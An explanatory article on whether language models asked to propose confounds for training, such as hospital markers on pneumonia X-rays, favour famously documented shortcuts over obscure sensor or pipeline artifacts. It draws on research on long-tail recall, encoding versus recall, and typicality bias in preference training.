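# Frequency and salience bias in the confounds that language models name

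## Confounds, domain randomization and the request for a list

In machine learning, a confound is a factor that varies with the label or the reward in training but isn't what the designer wants the system to learn. The label is the right answer for a training example, and the reward is the score a system earns when it learns by trial and error. A system that relies on a confound can do well throughout training and then fail when the confound no longer occurs with the right answer. Designers can counter this by varying the confound during training, but only if they have thought of it. A designer short of ideas can ask a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, for a list of things to vary. It is an open question whether such a list favours the confounds that people have written about most and misses those peculiar to one sensor or archive.

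### How an X-ray classifier learns the hospital

Suppose a team wants a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and collects 1,000 images from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats many very ill patients, and 300 of its images show pneumonia, compared with 10 from Hospital B. Only images from A have a small metal token in one corner. The numbers are invented, but the example is based on a real situation that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues examined in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018).

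Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier has no description of pneumonia to work from, so it can use any feature of the image that helps. The token helps a good deal because 30% of images with it show pneumonia, compared with 1% of images without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every image from A above every image from B would rank a random pneumonia image above a random healthy one about 78% of the time, counting ties as half.

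A shortcut is a confound that a trained model relies on, so the token is a shortcut if the classifier comes to rely on it. Datasets contain many confounds that never become shortcuts. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain the difference by a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). A careful reading of the lungs would be more predictive than the token. But the token is easier to extract, because it is a bright patch of the same shape on every image from A, whereas pneumonia is a faint clouding that differs from patient to patient. On their account, enough availability can make up for lower predictivity.

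Held-out images from both hospitals have the same tokens and disease rates as the training images, so the shortcut works on them too and ordinary testing will not expose the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons in which shape, size and position all separate the two classes. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot reveal which of these a network is using. Finding out requires data that differ systematically, such as X-rays from a third hospital that has no tokens.

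Formal definitions differ on what makes the token spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the label, beyond what the core features carry, during training but not in deployment. The two definitions disagree if the team uses its classifier only at Hospitals A and B. The token still predicts pneumonia there, so it is spurious under the first definition but not the second. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition. The task-based definition is the better guide for deciding what to vary, since designers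 often do not know where a system will be deployed.

The word "confounder" is also ambiguous. In causal inference it means a common cause of two things, so the confounder in the example would be the hospital, which accounts for both the token and the sicker patients. Many machine-learning papers call the token itself the confounder, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against. "Confound" in the wide sense defined above covers both the hospital and the token, and a designer would want to know about either.

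The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from correlations that data collection creates. Waterbirds spend their time near water, so a bird classifier that relies on the background is exploiting a fact about birds. A difference in file compression between two archives exists only because of how somebody assembled the data. General knowledge is enough to make someone suspect the water, but suspecting the compression requires knowing something about the archives, or at least about the flaws archives tend to have.

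This distinction is similar to, but not the same as, the one between famous shortcuts and obscure artifacts. A famous shortcut is one that many papers, courses and articles describe, with image background as the standard example. An obscure artifact is a confound that comes from a sensor, data pipeline or annotation process and that few or no texts describe. The metal token came from data collection but has become a stock example. Differences in labelling are less familiar. Zech and colleagues used three collections, each labelled in a different way. Curators labelled one by hand from the radiology reports, a proprietary program with hand-written rules labelled another, and a program that the researchers trained on 405 reports labelled the third. If Hospital A's program counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia and Hospital B's does not, part of what the classifier learns about Hospital A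 is how its program labels uncertain reports.

Rewards can be confounded as well as labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is about agents that pursue a proxy that correlated with the reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine an assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, and so learned to book restaurants. It had no reason in training to distinguish "where she prefers to meet" from "in a restaurant", because the absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of every example. There are always many such fixed features, and nobody would think to write most of them down.

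### What randomization covers

Domain randomization means varying chosen factors of the training environment at random so that a model cannot rely on them. Roboticists use it to train models in simulators, whose pictures and physics never exactly match the real world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hoped that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like one more variation. Their system had to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They randomized the distracting objects, the textures of the table, floor and robot, the camera's position and field of view, the lights, and the noise in the image. They kept the table's height fixed, which was a sensible way to simplify the geometry but gave the system no practice with a lower table.

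The team can get a similar effect without a simulator by editing the archived X-rays. It pastes the token onto a random half of all 2,000 images and erases it from the rest. The pneumonia rate is then about 15.5% both with and without the token. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the general case, in which two independent things determine each observation, a relevant part x and an irrelevant part e. For example, a rendering engine draws an object from its pose (x) and its texture (e). If the label does not depend on e, minimizing the average error over random draws of e encourages predictions that ignore e.

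This implies nothing about factors outside e. If Hospital A's software saves its images with a slightly different range of greys, that range still goes with a 30% rate of pneumonia, against 1% for Hospital B's, and a rule based on the greys ranks patients exactly as well as the token did before the team edited it. The theory of domain randomization has the same limit in its assumptions. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) writes the underlying hypothesis as P(φ_real) > 0, where φ_real is the parameters of the real world and P is the distribution from which the designer draws training worlds. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds on the loss from moving out of the simulator under the assumption that the real environment is in the set of simulated ones, which is false if a factor is stuck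 at the wrong value.

Protection extends somewhat beyond the factors on the list, because some other things change along with them. Moving a simulated lamp also moves the shadows, provided the simulator draws shadows. In the X-ray case, the team could leave the token alone and balance the hospitals instead, keeping all 700 healthy images from A but only 7 of the 300 with pneumonia, so that both hospitals have a rate of about 1%. This removes the advantage of using the token, the greys or any other mark of the hospital, named or not. But it also discards nearly all the pneumonia cases, and it leaves confounds that operate inside a hospital. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) points to patient positioning, because people who can walk stand for the X-ray, while people in intensive care lie down. Position would still correlate with illness at A after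 the balancing. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to be invariant to a related factor, the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which someone also had to pick.

Randomizing a modelled factor over a wider range can sometimes make up for a factor that the simulator lacks. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, describes work that estimates randomization ranges from real-world data to compensate for unmodelled effects. A wide range of friction might compensate for worn gears, but presumably not for a camera that drops every hundredth frame.

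Naming a factor is not enough, because the training data must also contain enough cases in which the confound and the right answer diverge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, when such cases are rare enough, a system can come close to the best average score and still pursue the wrong goal. Removing one shortcut may also lead a model to rely on another, a problem that *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists for future research. A list that names the token but omits the greys may therefore give less protection than its length suggests.

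Varying everything has drawbacks. A robot controller that has to cope with very different physics may be over-cautious on the ordinary robot, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), and implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong behaviour. Some factors are also part of the task. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that must reach a red target, which has to stay red when the rest of the scene is recoloured. The paper finds that the variation need not look realistic so long as it runs along dimensions that also vary in the real world, and notes that the choice of dimensions "is often left to human design".

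In practice, designers choose what to randomize from habit and then correct the choice. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) calls the choice highly task dependent and lists the usual candidates, which are masses and geometries for tasks where physics matters, and textures, lighting and field of view for tasks where vision matters. Leibovich and colleagues describe repeatedly adjusting the randomization after seeing how the robot performs, and on their grasping task each evaluation takes 60 to 75 minutes of robot time. A good initial list would save some of those rounds.

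### The request, and three abilities it can be mistaken for

The designer describes the task to a language model in a few sentences (chest X-rays, pneumonia, two hospitals) and asks which misleading cues a classifier might pick up, or which factors to vary in training. The confounds or factors that the language model names in answer to this open question are its proposal list. Asking it to set ranges for parameters that a simulator already exposes is an easier request, because someone else has already chosen which factors to vary.

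Naming a confound unprompted, recognizing one when shown it, and finding one in data are different abilities. Recognition can be tested with a question such as "Could a difference in grey levels between the two hospitals mislead the classifier?" A yes may reflect knowledge of the confound, or the model may answer yes to every plausible suggestion, so a fair test has to include wrong suggestions. In a test of finding confounds in data, the model gets the image files, the scanner settings and the disease rates by site, and has to detect that the grey levels differ and that the difference correlates with the label.

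A model can have any of these abilities without the others. It might recognize the problem with the greys but never mention it, or confidently name the token for an archive in which no image has one. A proposal list by itself is evidence only of what the model names, and someone still has to check each item against the data.

### Frequency bias and salience bias

Two different biases can skew a model's list. Frequency bias is better recall of facts that appear more often in the model's training text, where recall means producing a stored fact in answer to a question. Salience bias is a tendency to list the most typical answers more often than differences in stored knowledge explain.

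Suppose the list for the X-ray classifier omits patient position. The designer then asks a narrower question, how an X-ray of a patient in intensive care usually differs from one of a patient who walked in. If the model answers that the patient in intensive care was probably lying down, it could recall the fact but left it off the list. If this happens mostly with untypical confounds, it is salience bias. If the model cannot answer the narrower question either, it cannot recall the fact, and if such gaps are most common for facts that few texts mention, that is frequency bias. Typical answers tend to be the ones people write about often, so both biases push a list the same way, and the designer cannot tell from the list alone which is at work. The difference matters to the designer because better questions may draw out a fact that the model can recall, but somebody probably has to supply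 the information if it cannot.

### What would count against the suspicion

The suspicion about proposal lists consists of three claims: they overrepresent famous shortcuts, they omit obscure artifacts, and a model that seems to rediscover a known case may be reproducing it from its training data.

The claim that backgrounds and textures are overrepresented requires that they make up a larger share of the lists than of the confounds actually present in comparable datasets, or that they are listed even when the task description rules them out, as with a camera that only ever faces the same grey plate. Their appearance on many lists is not enough, because they may be just as common in real datasets. It would cast serious doubt on the claim if an audit of real datasets found famous shortcuts in about the same proportion as the lists do, and if "background" disappeared from the list for the grey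 plate.

Omission is harder to test fairly. The test has to use artifacts that a knowledgeable engineer could have guessed from the description, which rules out a firmware fault that nothing in the description hints at. It also needs a rule for vague entries. Sensor noise, for example, is a textbook item of domain randomization, but listing it does not identify the one detector at Hospital A with a dead column of pixels. The claim would fail if models, in lists of ordinary length, named such artifacts specifically enough to act on about as often as they named famous shortcuts that do similar damage. It would be much less interesting if experienced engineers given the same description missed the same artifacts.

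A model that names the metal token as a confound for a pneumonia classifier may have inferred it from the fact that hospitals mark their images and treat different patients. It may equally have recalled it from Zech and colleagues or a retelling, and the answer would look the same. Equal success on confounds that could not have appeared in the model's training data would be evidence against memory. Experimenters can, for instance, plant confounds in data themselves, so that they know the right answer. The planted confounds would need to be about as easy to infer as the famous ones. Otherwise, worse performance on them could mean either that the model had relied on memory for the famous ones or that the planted ones were harder.

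## How often a fact was written about and whether a model can recall it

Researchers have studied frequency bias mainly with trivia questions. Each question has one right answer, and when a model's training text is public, researchers can count the documents that contain the answer. Counting the texts that describe a particular confound would be much harder, because a confound can have several names and take a paragraph to explain. Most of the evidence is therefore about topics such as birthplaces and bands, and it applies to confounds only by analogy.

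### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) made one of the first large counts of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They studied how language models handle the long tail, the many facts that each appear in few training documents. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. Since a text may call him "Alighieri", they used an entity linker, which matches names in a text to entries in a database. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, most of them built for training language models, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

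The counts are rough. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something pertinent. The other 40% didn't help, since a document can mention Dante and Florence without connecting them. The researchers also dropped every question for which they found no relevant document, assuming the linker had made a mistake. That was sensible for trivia, but it limits their results to facts that somebody had written down in the training text.

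They then tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, on two standard collections of factual questions. In both families, accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

It mattered that the two names appeared in the same document. The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also predicts accuracy, but only because common names tend to appear together more often. Among questions whose two names shared fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy. If confounds behave in the same way, thousands of documents about chest X-rays and thousands more about image compression would be little help. The number that discuss compression as something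 that misleads an X-ray classifier would matter, so compression could be an obscure confound even though everyone in the field has heard of it.

### Whether frequency is the cause

To check whether questions about rare facts are harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well human annotators answered them with the relevant Wikipedia text available. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers suggest that rare facts tend to make for simpler questions and come from shorter articles.

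They also ran an experiment in which they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. Then they picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. The two models differed little on questions that had lost only a few, because the first model had already failed most of those. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and this reduction in training may account for some of the drop. Even so, the result is good evidence that the documents were responsible for the correct answers.

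The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explains why the way language models learn would lead one to expect this. During training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and each error shifts its parameters slightly. On average, the shift due to a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A rare fact produces a few small shifts, which later text may undo. The model can also reduce its error on a rare fact without learning it, by predicting what usually appears in that sort of sentence. In the survey's example, a model assumes that somebody born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. The survey does not discuss confounds, but the corresponding mistake in a proposal list would be to offer "image background" for an archive whose real problem is its range of greys.

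### Larger models, more text and retrieval

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. They extended the line for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people or a strong system trained specifically for the task. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15 for competitive accuracy, and the estimate varied with the models and questions used. The extrapolation assumes that only size changes, and the later results described below suggest that it underestimated what models would come to store.

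More training text also seemed unlikely to help. The five collections came from different projects, but the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement). A designer who asks another company's model to fill the gaps in one model's list may therefore get little help, since the two have probably learned from text with similar gaps.

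Supplying the missing text worked much better. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo models a passage of about 300 words containing the answer, accuracy rose steeply, especially for rare facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do. In a more realistic test, a keyword search picked three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The search still improved accuracy at every level of frequency, and again most for rare facts, although it was slightly less successful at finding them. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) independently found that accuracy rose with frequency and that retrieval helped with rare facts, using an entity's popularity on Wikipedia as a stand-in for document counts. Retrieval can only find what somebody has recorded, so for a fault in a laboratory's own pipeline, it would probably have to search the project's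 records.

### Statements about causes

The claim that patient position misleads a pneumonia classifier is causal, so it is more like "smoking causes lung cancer" than like a poet's birthplace. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) counted causal statements like these. They suspected that models answer causal questions by repeating text from their training data, a concern that also applies to the standard causal benchmarks.

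They used OLMo and BLOOM, two models of about seven billion parameters, because the training text of both (Dolma for OLMo and ROOTS for BLOOM) is public and searchable. For each pair of events, they searched the text for "X causes Y" and about twenty variants, such as "X leads to Y" and "Y is a result of X". They asked the model "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?", generated ten answers to each question and took the majority. They then grouped the pairs by how often the statement occurred and compared average accuracy across the groups.

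Accuracy generally rose from the rarer groups to the more common ones. On pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.87 for OLMo and 0.90 for BLOOM. On pairs from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web, it was 0.95 for OLMo and 0.69 for BLOOM. The linear correlations were lower, at 0.50 and 0.38 for OLMo and 0.61 and 0.01 for BLOOM. One would expect this difference if each further mention raises accuracy by less than the one before, because accuracy then keeps rising but not in a straight line.

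These correlations probably make the relation look tighter than it is, since averaging within a group hides the differences between individual pairs. The BLOOM correlations are also weak evidence of what the model has learned, because its accuracy was barely better than guessing. With three worked examples in the prompt, BLOOM scored 50.4% on ConceptNet and 50.9% on CauseNet, while guessing would score 50% because half the statements in each set are reversed. The OLMo correlations are better evidence, since OLMo scored about 71% on both sets.

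False statements also matter. Feng and colleagues found "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times in Dolma and the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking", 99 times. The counts are closer for other pairs. Models tended to be less confident of a true relation when its reverse was relatively common, where confidence is the share of the ten answers that were "yes". If this holds for confounds, a model will be less confident of an artifact that two papers report and two others dismiss than its four mentions suggest.

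No search can find every wording of a causal claim, and common relations may be easier to guess than rare ones. To avoid both problems, the researchers invented 100 relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these relations into a sample of 100,000 Dolma documents, at frequencies of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 mentions, and trained OLMo further on the result. Accuracy rose with each increase in frequency. The model could not have guessed relations between invented words, so the rise must come from repetition. In further versions, the researchers kept 1,000 correct mentions of each relation and added up to 1,000 that reversed or denied it, which lowered the model's confidence.

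All these tests used yes-or-no questions, so they measured recognition. A designer who asks for a list of confounds needs the model to recall them. Frequency seems likely to matter at least as much when a model has to produce the relation itself, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

They also found that the situation matters as well as frequency. For 100 well-established relations from ConceptNet, they used the language model GPT-4o to write scenarios that made the relation more or less plausible. For instance, rain is unlikely to cause flooding if it is light and the city has good drains. Without a scenario, GPT-4o's answer was yes for 87% of the relations. With a scenario that weakened the relation, this fell to 35%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage with scenarios it had written itself, but OLMo's figure also fell, from 90% to 62%. A description of the situation can evidently override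 a common association some of the time. That is encouraging for a designer whose task description rules out image background, although rejecting a suggestion is easier than leaving it off a list.

### Stored facts that a question does not bring out

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or the question may not have prompted the model to recall it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that measures encoding, recall and recognition separately for the same fact.

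The researchers take their facts from Wikipedia, and each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A fact is encoded if the model has stored it. To test this, the researchers reproduce the conditions under which the model would have learned the fact, by giving it the article up to the word "bassist" and letting it continue. In a second test, they give it the same text but replace the unfinished sentence with a question.

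In the recall test, the model answers questions without the article. A direct question asks for the detail that comes later in the article (who was the bassist?), and a reverse question asks for the detail that comes earlier (which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?). Each question has two wordings, one close to the article and one more conversational. In the recognition test, the model gets the same four questions, each with four possible answers to choose from.

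The model answers each question q eight times. Another language model marks the answers, and the question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right, or that avoid the question, do not count. If E is the set of two encoding questions about a fact and Q the set of four recall questions, the definitions are:

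- the model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E;
- the model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

The researchers test knowledge both with and without thinking, meaning the intermediate text or computation a model produces before it answers. They always test encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks first might work the answer out from other facts.

They applied this to 2,150 facts and 13 models, which produced more than four million answers. Below are the results for five of the models, as percentages of facts.

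| Model | Encoded | Encoded and recalled without thinking | Encoded and recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 25–33%.) The larger of the two Gemma models, with 27 billion parameters, encoded over five times as many facts as the smaller, with 1 billion, but even with thinking it failed to recall about two fifths of the facts it had encoded.

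This changes how to read the forecast of 10^18 parameters. Kandpal and colleagues could not tell whether BLOOM lacked a fact or had stored it but could not recall it, so they attributed the shortfall to learning. The two studies used different questions, so their percentages are not comparable. But the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had already stored almost all of the Wikipedia facts they were tested on.

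The definitions make some of the gap between encoding and recall inevitable, because a model needs only one success out of two to encode a fact but four out of four to know it. They do not explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 still failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded even when the reverse questions are ignored. The encoding figures may also be somewhat too high, because a passage of about a hundred words contains clues. The researchers tried to exclude answers that the passage gave away, and Gemma3-1b's 14% suggests that few were obvious, but a stronger model may guess better.

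### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a difference of about 21 points.

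Multiplying the encoding rate by the recall rate shows how much each contributes to frequency bias. Gemini-3-Pro recalled about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as reliably as popular ones, but recalled encoded facts at the same rate, it would still have recalled only 63% of the rare ones. Nearly all of this model's frequency bias therefore comes from recall. Ten of the 13 models had a much larger gap in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, so a designer running a small model locally has more reason to suspect that a rare fact was never encoded.

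Page views are a crude measure of rarity because they count readers rather than documents. The researchers expect a more direct measure to show a stronger effect.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 answered direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models showed this kind of difference, which earlier researchers had called the reversal curse. But models can often recognize an answer that they fail to produce. Given four options, nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. These results count against the conclusion, drawn by some earlier researchers, that a model which learns "A is B" does not learn the connection from B to A.

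Wording made much less difference. Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to the article's with conversational wording in 104 statistical tests, across all models and question types, and found no significant effect.

### What thinking recovers

Models trained to think before they answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not otherwise recall. The gains were largest where recall had been weakest. In Gemini-3-Pro, thinking raised recall of rare facts by 20 points and recall of popular facts by 11. With thinking, the model recalled rare facts nearly as well as it recalled popular facts without thinking. In GPT-5, thinking reduced the difference between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

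Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored, even when a question requires no working out. A model asked where Oasis played their first show might first write about the band's early years in Manchester, and this might bring up the name of the club. Thinking might instead just make the answers more varied, so that one in eight happens to be right, but variety alone cannot explain why it also made correct answers more consistent in these models. Another possibility is that the model deduces the answer from other things it has stored. If that were the main reason, one might expect thinking to also help with facts the model had not encoded, but it recovered only 5–20% of those. Calderon and colleagues admit that this does not rule out deduction, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the facts from which it could deduce it.

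Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step was less effective. The Gemma models became more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right, but they gave correct answers less consistently. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The researchers suspect that the benefit depends on special training, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### What this means for a confound missing from a list

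If confounds are like the facts in this test, a model may have stored a confound that it does not list. Patient position is a good candidate, because at least one published paper describes it as a confound in X-rays. The narrower question suggested earlier, about X-rays of patients in intensive care, tests only recall, so a wrong answer would not show whether the model has stored the fact. One could test storage by giving the model the opening of a paper that describes the problem, stopping just before the words "lie down", and seeing how the model continues.

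If the model completes the passage but cannot answer the narrower question, the designer may not have to supply the fact. Turning on thinking is the obvious first thing to try to get the model to recall it. This test requires already knowing which confound to look for, so it is more useful to researchers who study proposal lists than to a designer who wants one.

The gap between encoding and recall also makes frequency bias and salience bias harder to separate. If models store rare confounds almost as often as common ones but have more trouble recalling them, a researcher who checks only whether a model has stored a confound would mistake a failure of recall for salience bias. A fair comparison has to use confounds that the model can recall equally well when asked about them directly.

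### From the task to its confound

None of these experiments involved proposal lists, so what follows is an inference. Asking which confounds might affect a task may resemble asking a reverse question. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Patients in intensive care lie down for their X-rays, which can mislead a classifier for pneumonia." The sentence mentions the confound before the task, but the designer starts from the task and asks for the confound. The evidence from Wikipedia suggests that a model would then be less likely to produce the confound, even if it could recognize it.

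In a paper about a shortcut, the task usually appears in the title and the confound appears later, so a request that starts from the task follows the paper's own order. Famous shortcuts have a further advantage because other authors have described them in both orders. An obscure artifact may appear only in a scanner's manual, listed under the name of the part that causes it, and the manual may not mention classifiers. In that case the model has to connect two facts, that a detector leaves a faint line in its images and that one of the hospitals uses that detector. Calderon and colleagues tested only facts that can be recalled in a single step.

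Direction alone would be a modest handicap. It lowered GPT-5's score by only 9 points, and thinking removed most of that gap. The lack of clues in the designer's request may be a bigger problem. Reverse questions in the Wikipedia test had to have exactly one answer, so the researchers added details where necessary. For example, several films could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question asking which film premiered there also had to name the director. A designer who asks what might mislead a pneumonia classifier gives no detail that points to patient position. That question also has many acceptable answers, so a model can list sensible ones without recalling patient position.

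If this is right, rewording the same request, for instance by asking for "biases" instead of "confounds", is unlikely to help much. It may be more productive to ask what each machine, file format or labelling procedure tends to do to the data. Designers can list these items from the project's own inventory without knowing which of them cause trouble.

### Faults that appear in no text

Wikipedia is a favourable source for testing which facts a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues chose it because developers almost certainly include it in their training text. They describe its contents as relatively prominent and warn that their findings may not hold elsewhere. Even the least visited pages in their sample cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article and described in plain sentences. By contrast, the fact that a script resized one hospital's images twice may be recorded only in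 a code comment, or remembered only by the person who wrote the script.

The survey by Badhe and colleagues includes sparsely documented technical practices in the long tail, along with rare names and minor languages. It reports that models do poorly in specialized fields, and cites a study of rare diseases in which open-source models missed about 60% of them even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. There is no reason to expect the 95–98% that the best models achieved on Wikipedia to hold for faults in scanners and data pipelines.

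A model cannot recall a fault that appears in no text, so it has to infer the fault. This may still work, because similar faults can be well documented. Many texts explain that detectors develop dead pixels and that resizing an image blurs it. A model that can recall these facts could suggest checking for either problem at Hospital A, even though no text says that Hospital A has it.

Researchers could measure how often models have stored these general facts. Calderon and colleagues built their test with an automated procedure that they say may work on other collections of text. Researchers could apply it to scanner manuals, dataset documentation and public reports of software faults. The results would show whether models fail to store what engineers write about such artifacts, or store most of it but fail to recall it, as they do with Wikipedia.

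## Why repeated requests return the same typical answers

A language model may recall a confound when asked about it directly but leave it off a list. This happens partly because of how models choose words, and probably also because of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both also limit what a designer gains by asking again.

### How a model picks the next item

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that each confound is one token. For the first item on its list, the model might give "background" a probability of 50%, "lighting" 25%, "texture" 16% and "compression" 1%, and divide the other 8% among hundreds of rarer confounds. With these invented numbers, compression would come first on about one list in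 a hundred.

Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. In top-p sampling, a common method, setting p = 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% probability. Here those are background, lighting and texture, so compression would never come first, however often the designer asked.

When a model writes a long list of confounds, it usually avoids repeating the most likely ones once it has listed them, so the probabilities of the others rise. One request for thirty confounds could therefore turn up one that a hundred requests for a single confound would miss.

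### Whether raters reward the familiar

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and usually on human preferences as well. In preference training, people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

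Models trained this way often give a narrower range of answers, which researchers call mode collapse. Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that researchers use the term loosely. It generally means that a model's output concentrates on what was most common in its training data and loses much of the rest.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace some of the narrowing to the people who rate the answers. They propose that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text even when it is no more useful. In their model, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

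r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. The base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

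Preference training also penalizes a model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. Under the assumed reward, the best possible outcome of the training is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When answers are equally useful, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model is ten times as likely to answer "background" as "compression", and α equals β. Then γ is 2, and the trained model is a hundred times as likely to answer "background" as "compression". In this calculation, training doesn't remove compression from what the model has stored but makes the model less likely to mention it, which is salience bias.

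For confounds, the assumption that raters see the answers as equally useful is realistic. A rater who can't inspect Hospital A's archive can't know that its range of greys does more harm than its metal token. If anything, the token looks like the better suggestion because the rater may have heard of it.

However, the HelpSteer raters may have been rewarding clarity or good organization, which may be more common in text to which a base model assigns high probability. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so inserting 0.57 into the formula would not predict how much the range of a particular model's answers will narrow.

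Raters do not seem to be the whole cause either. Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu-3, a family of open models with saved versions from each stage of training, on a poem-writing task. They measured diversity as the average dissimilarity between poems, in percent. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked directly for a poem, the model scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the drop therefore happened before the preference training that the theory describes.

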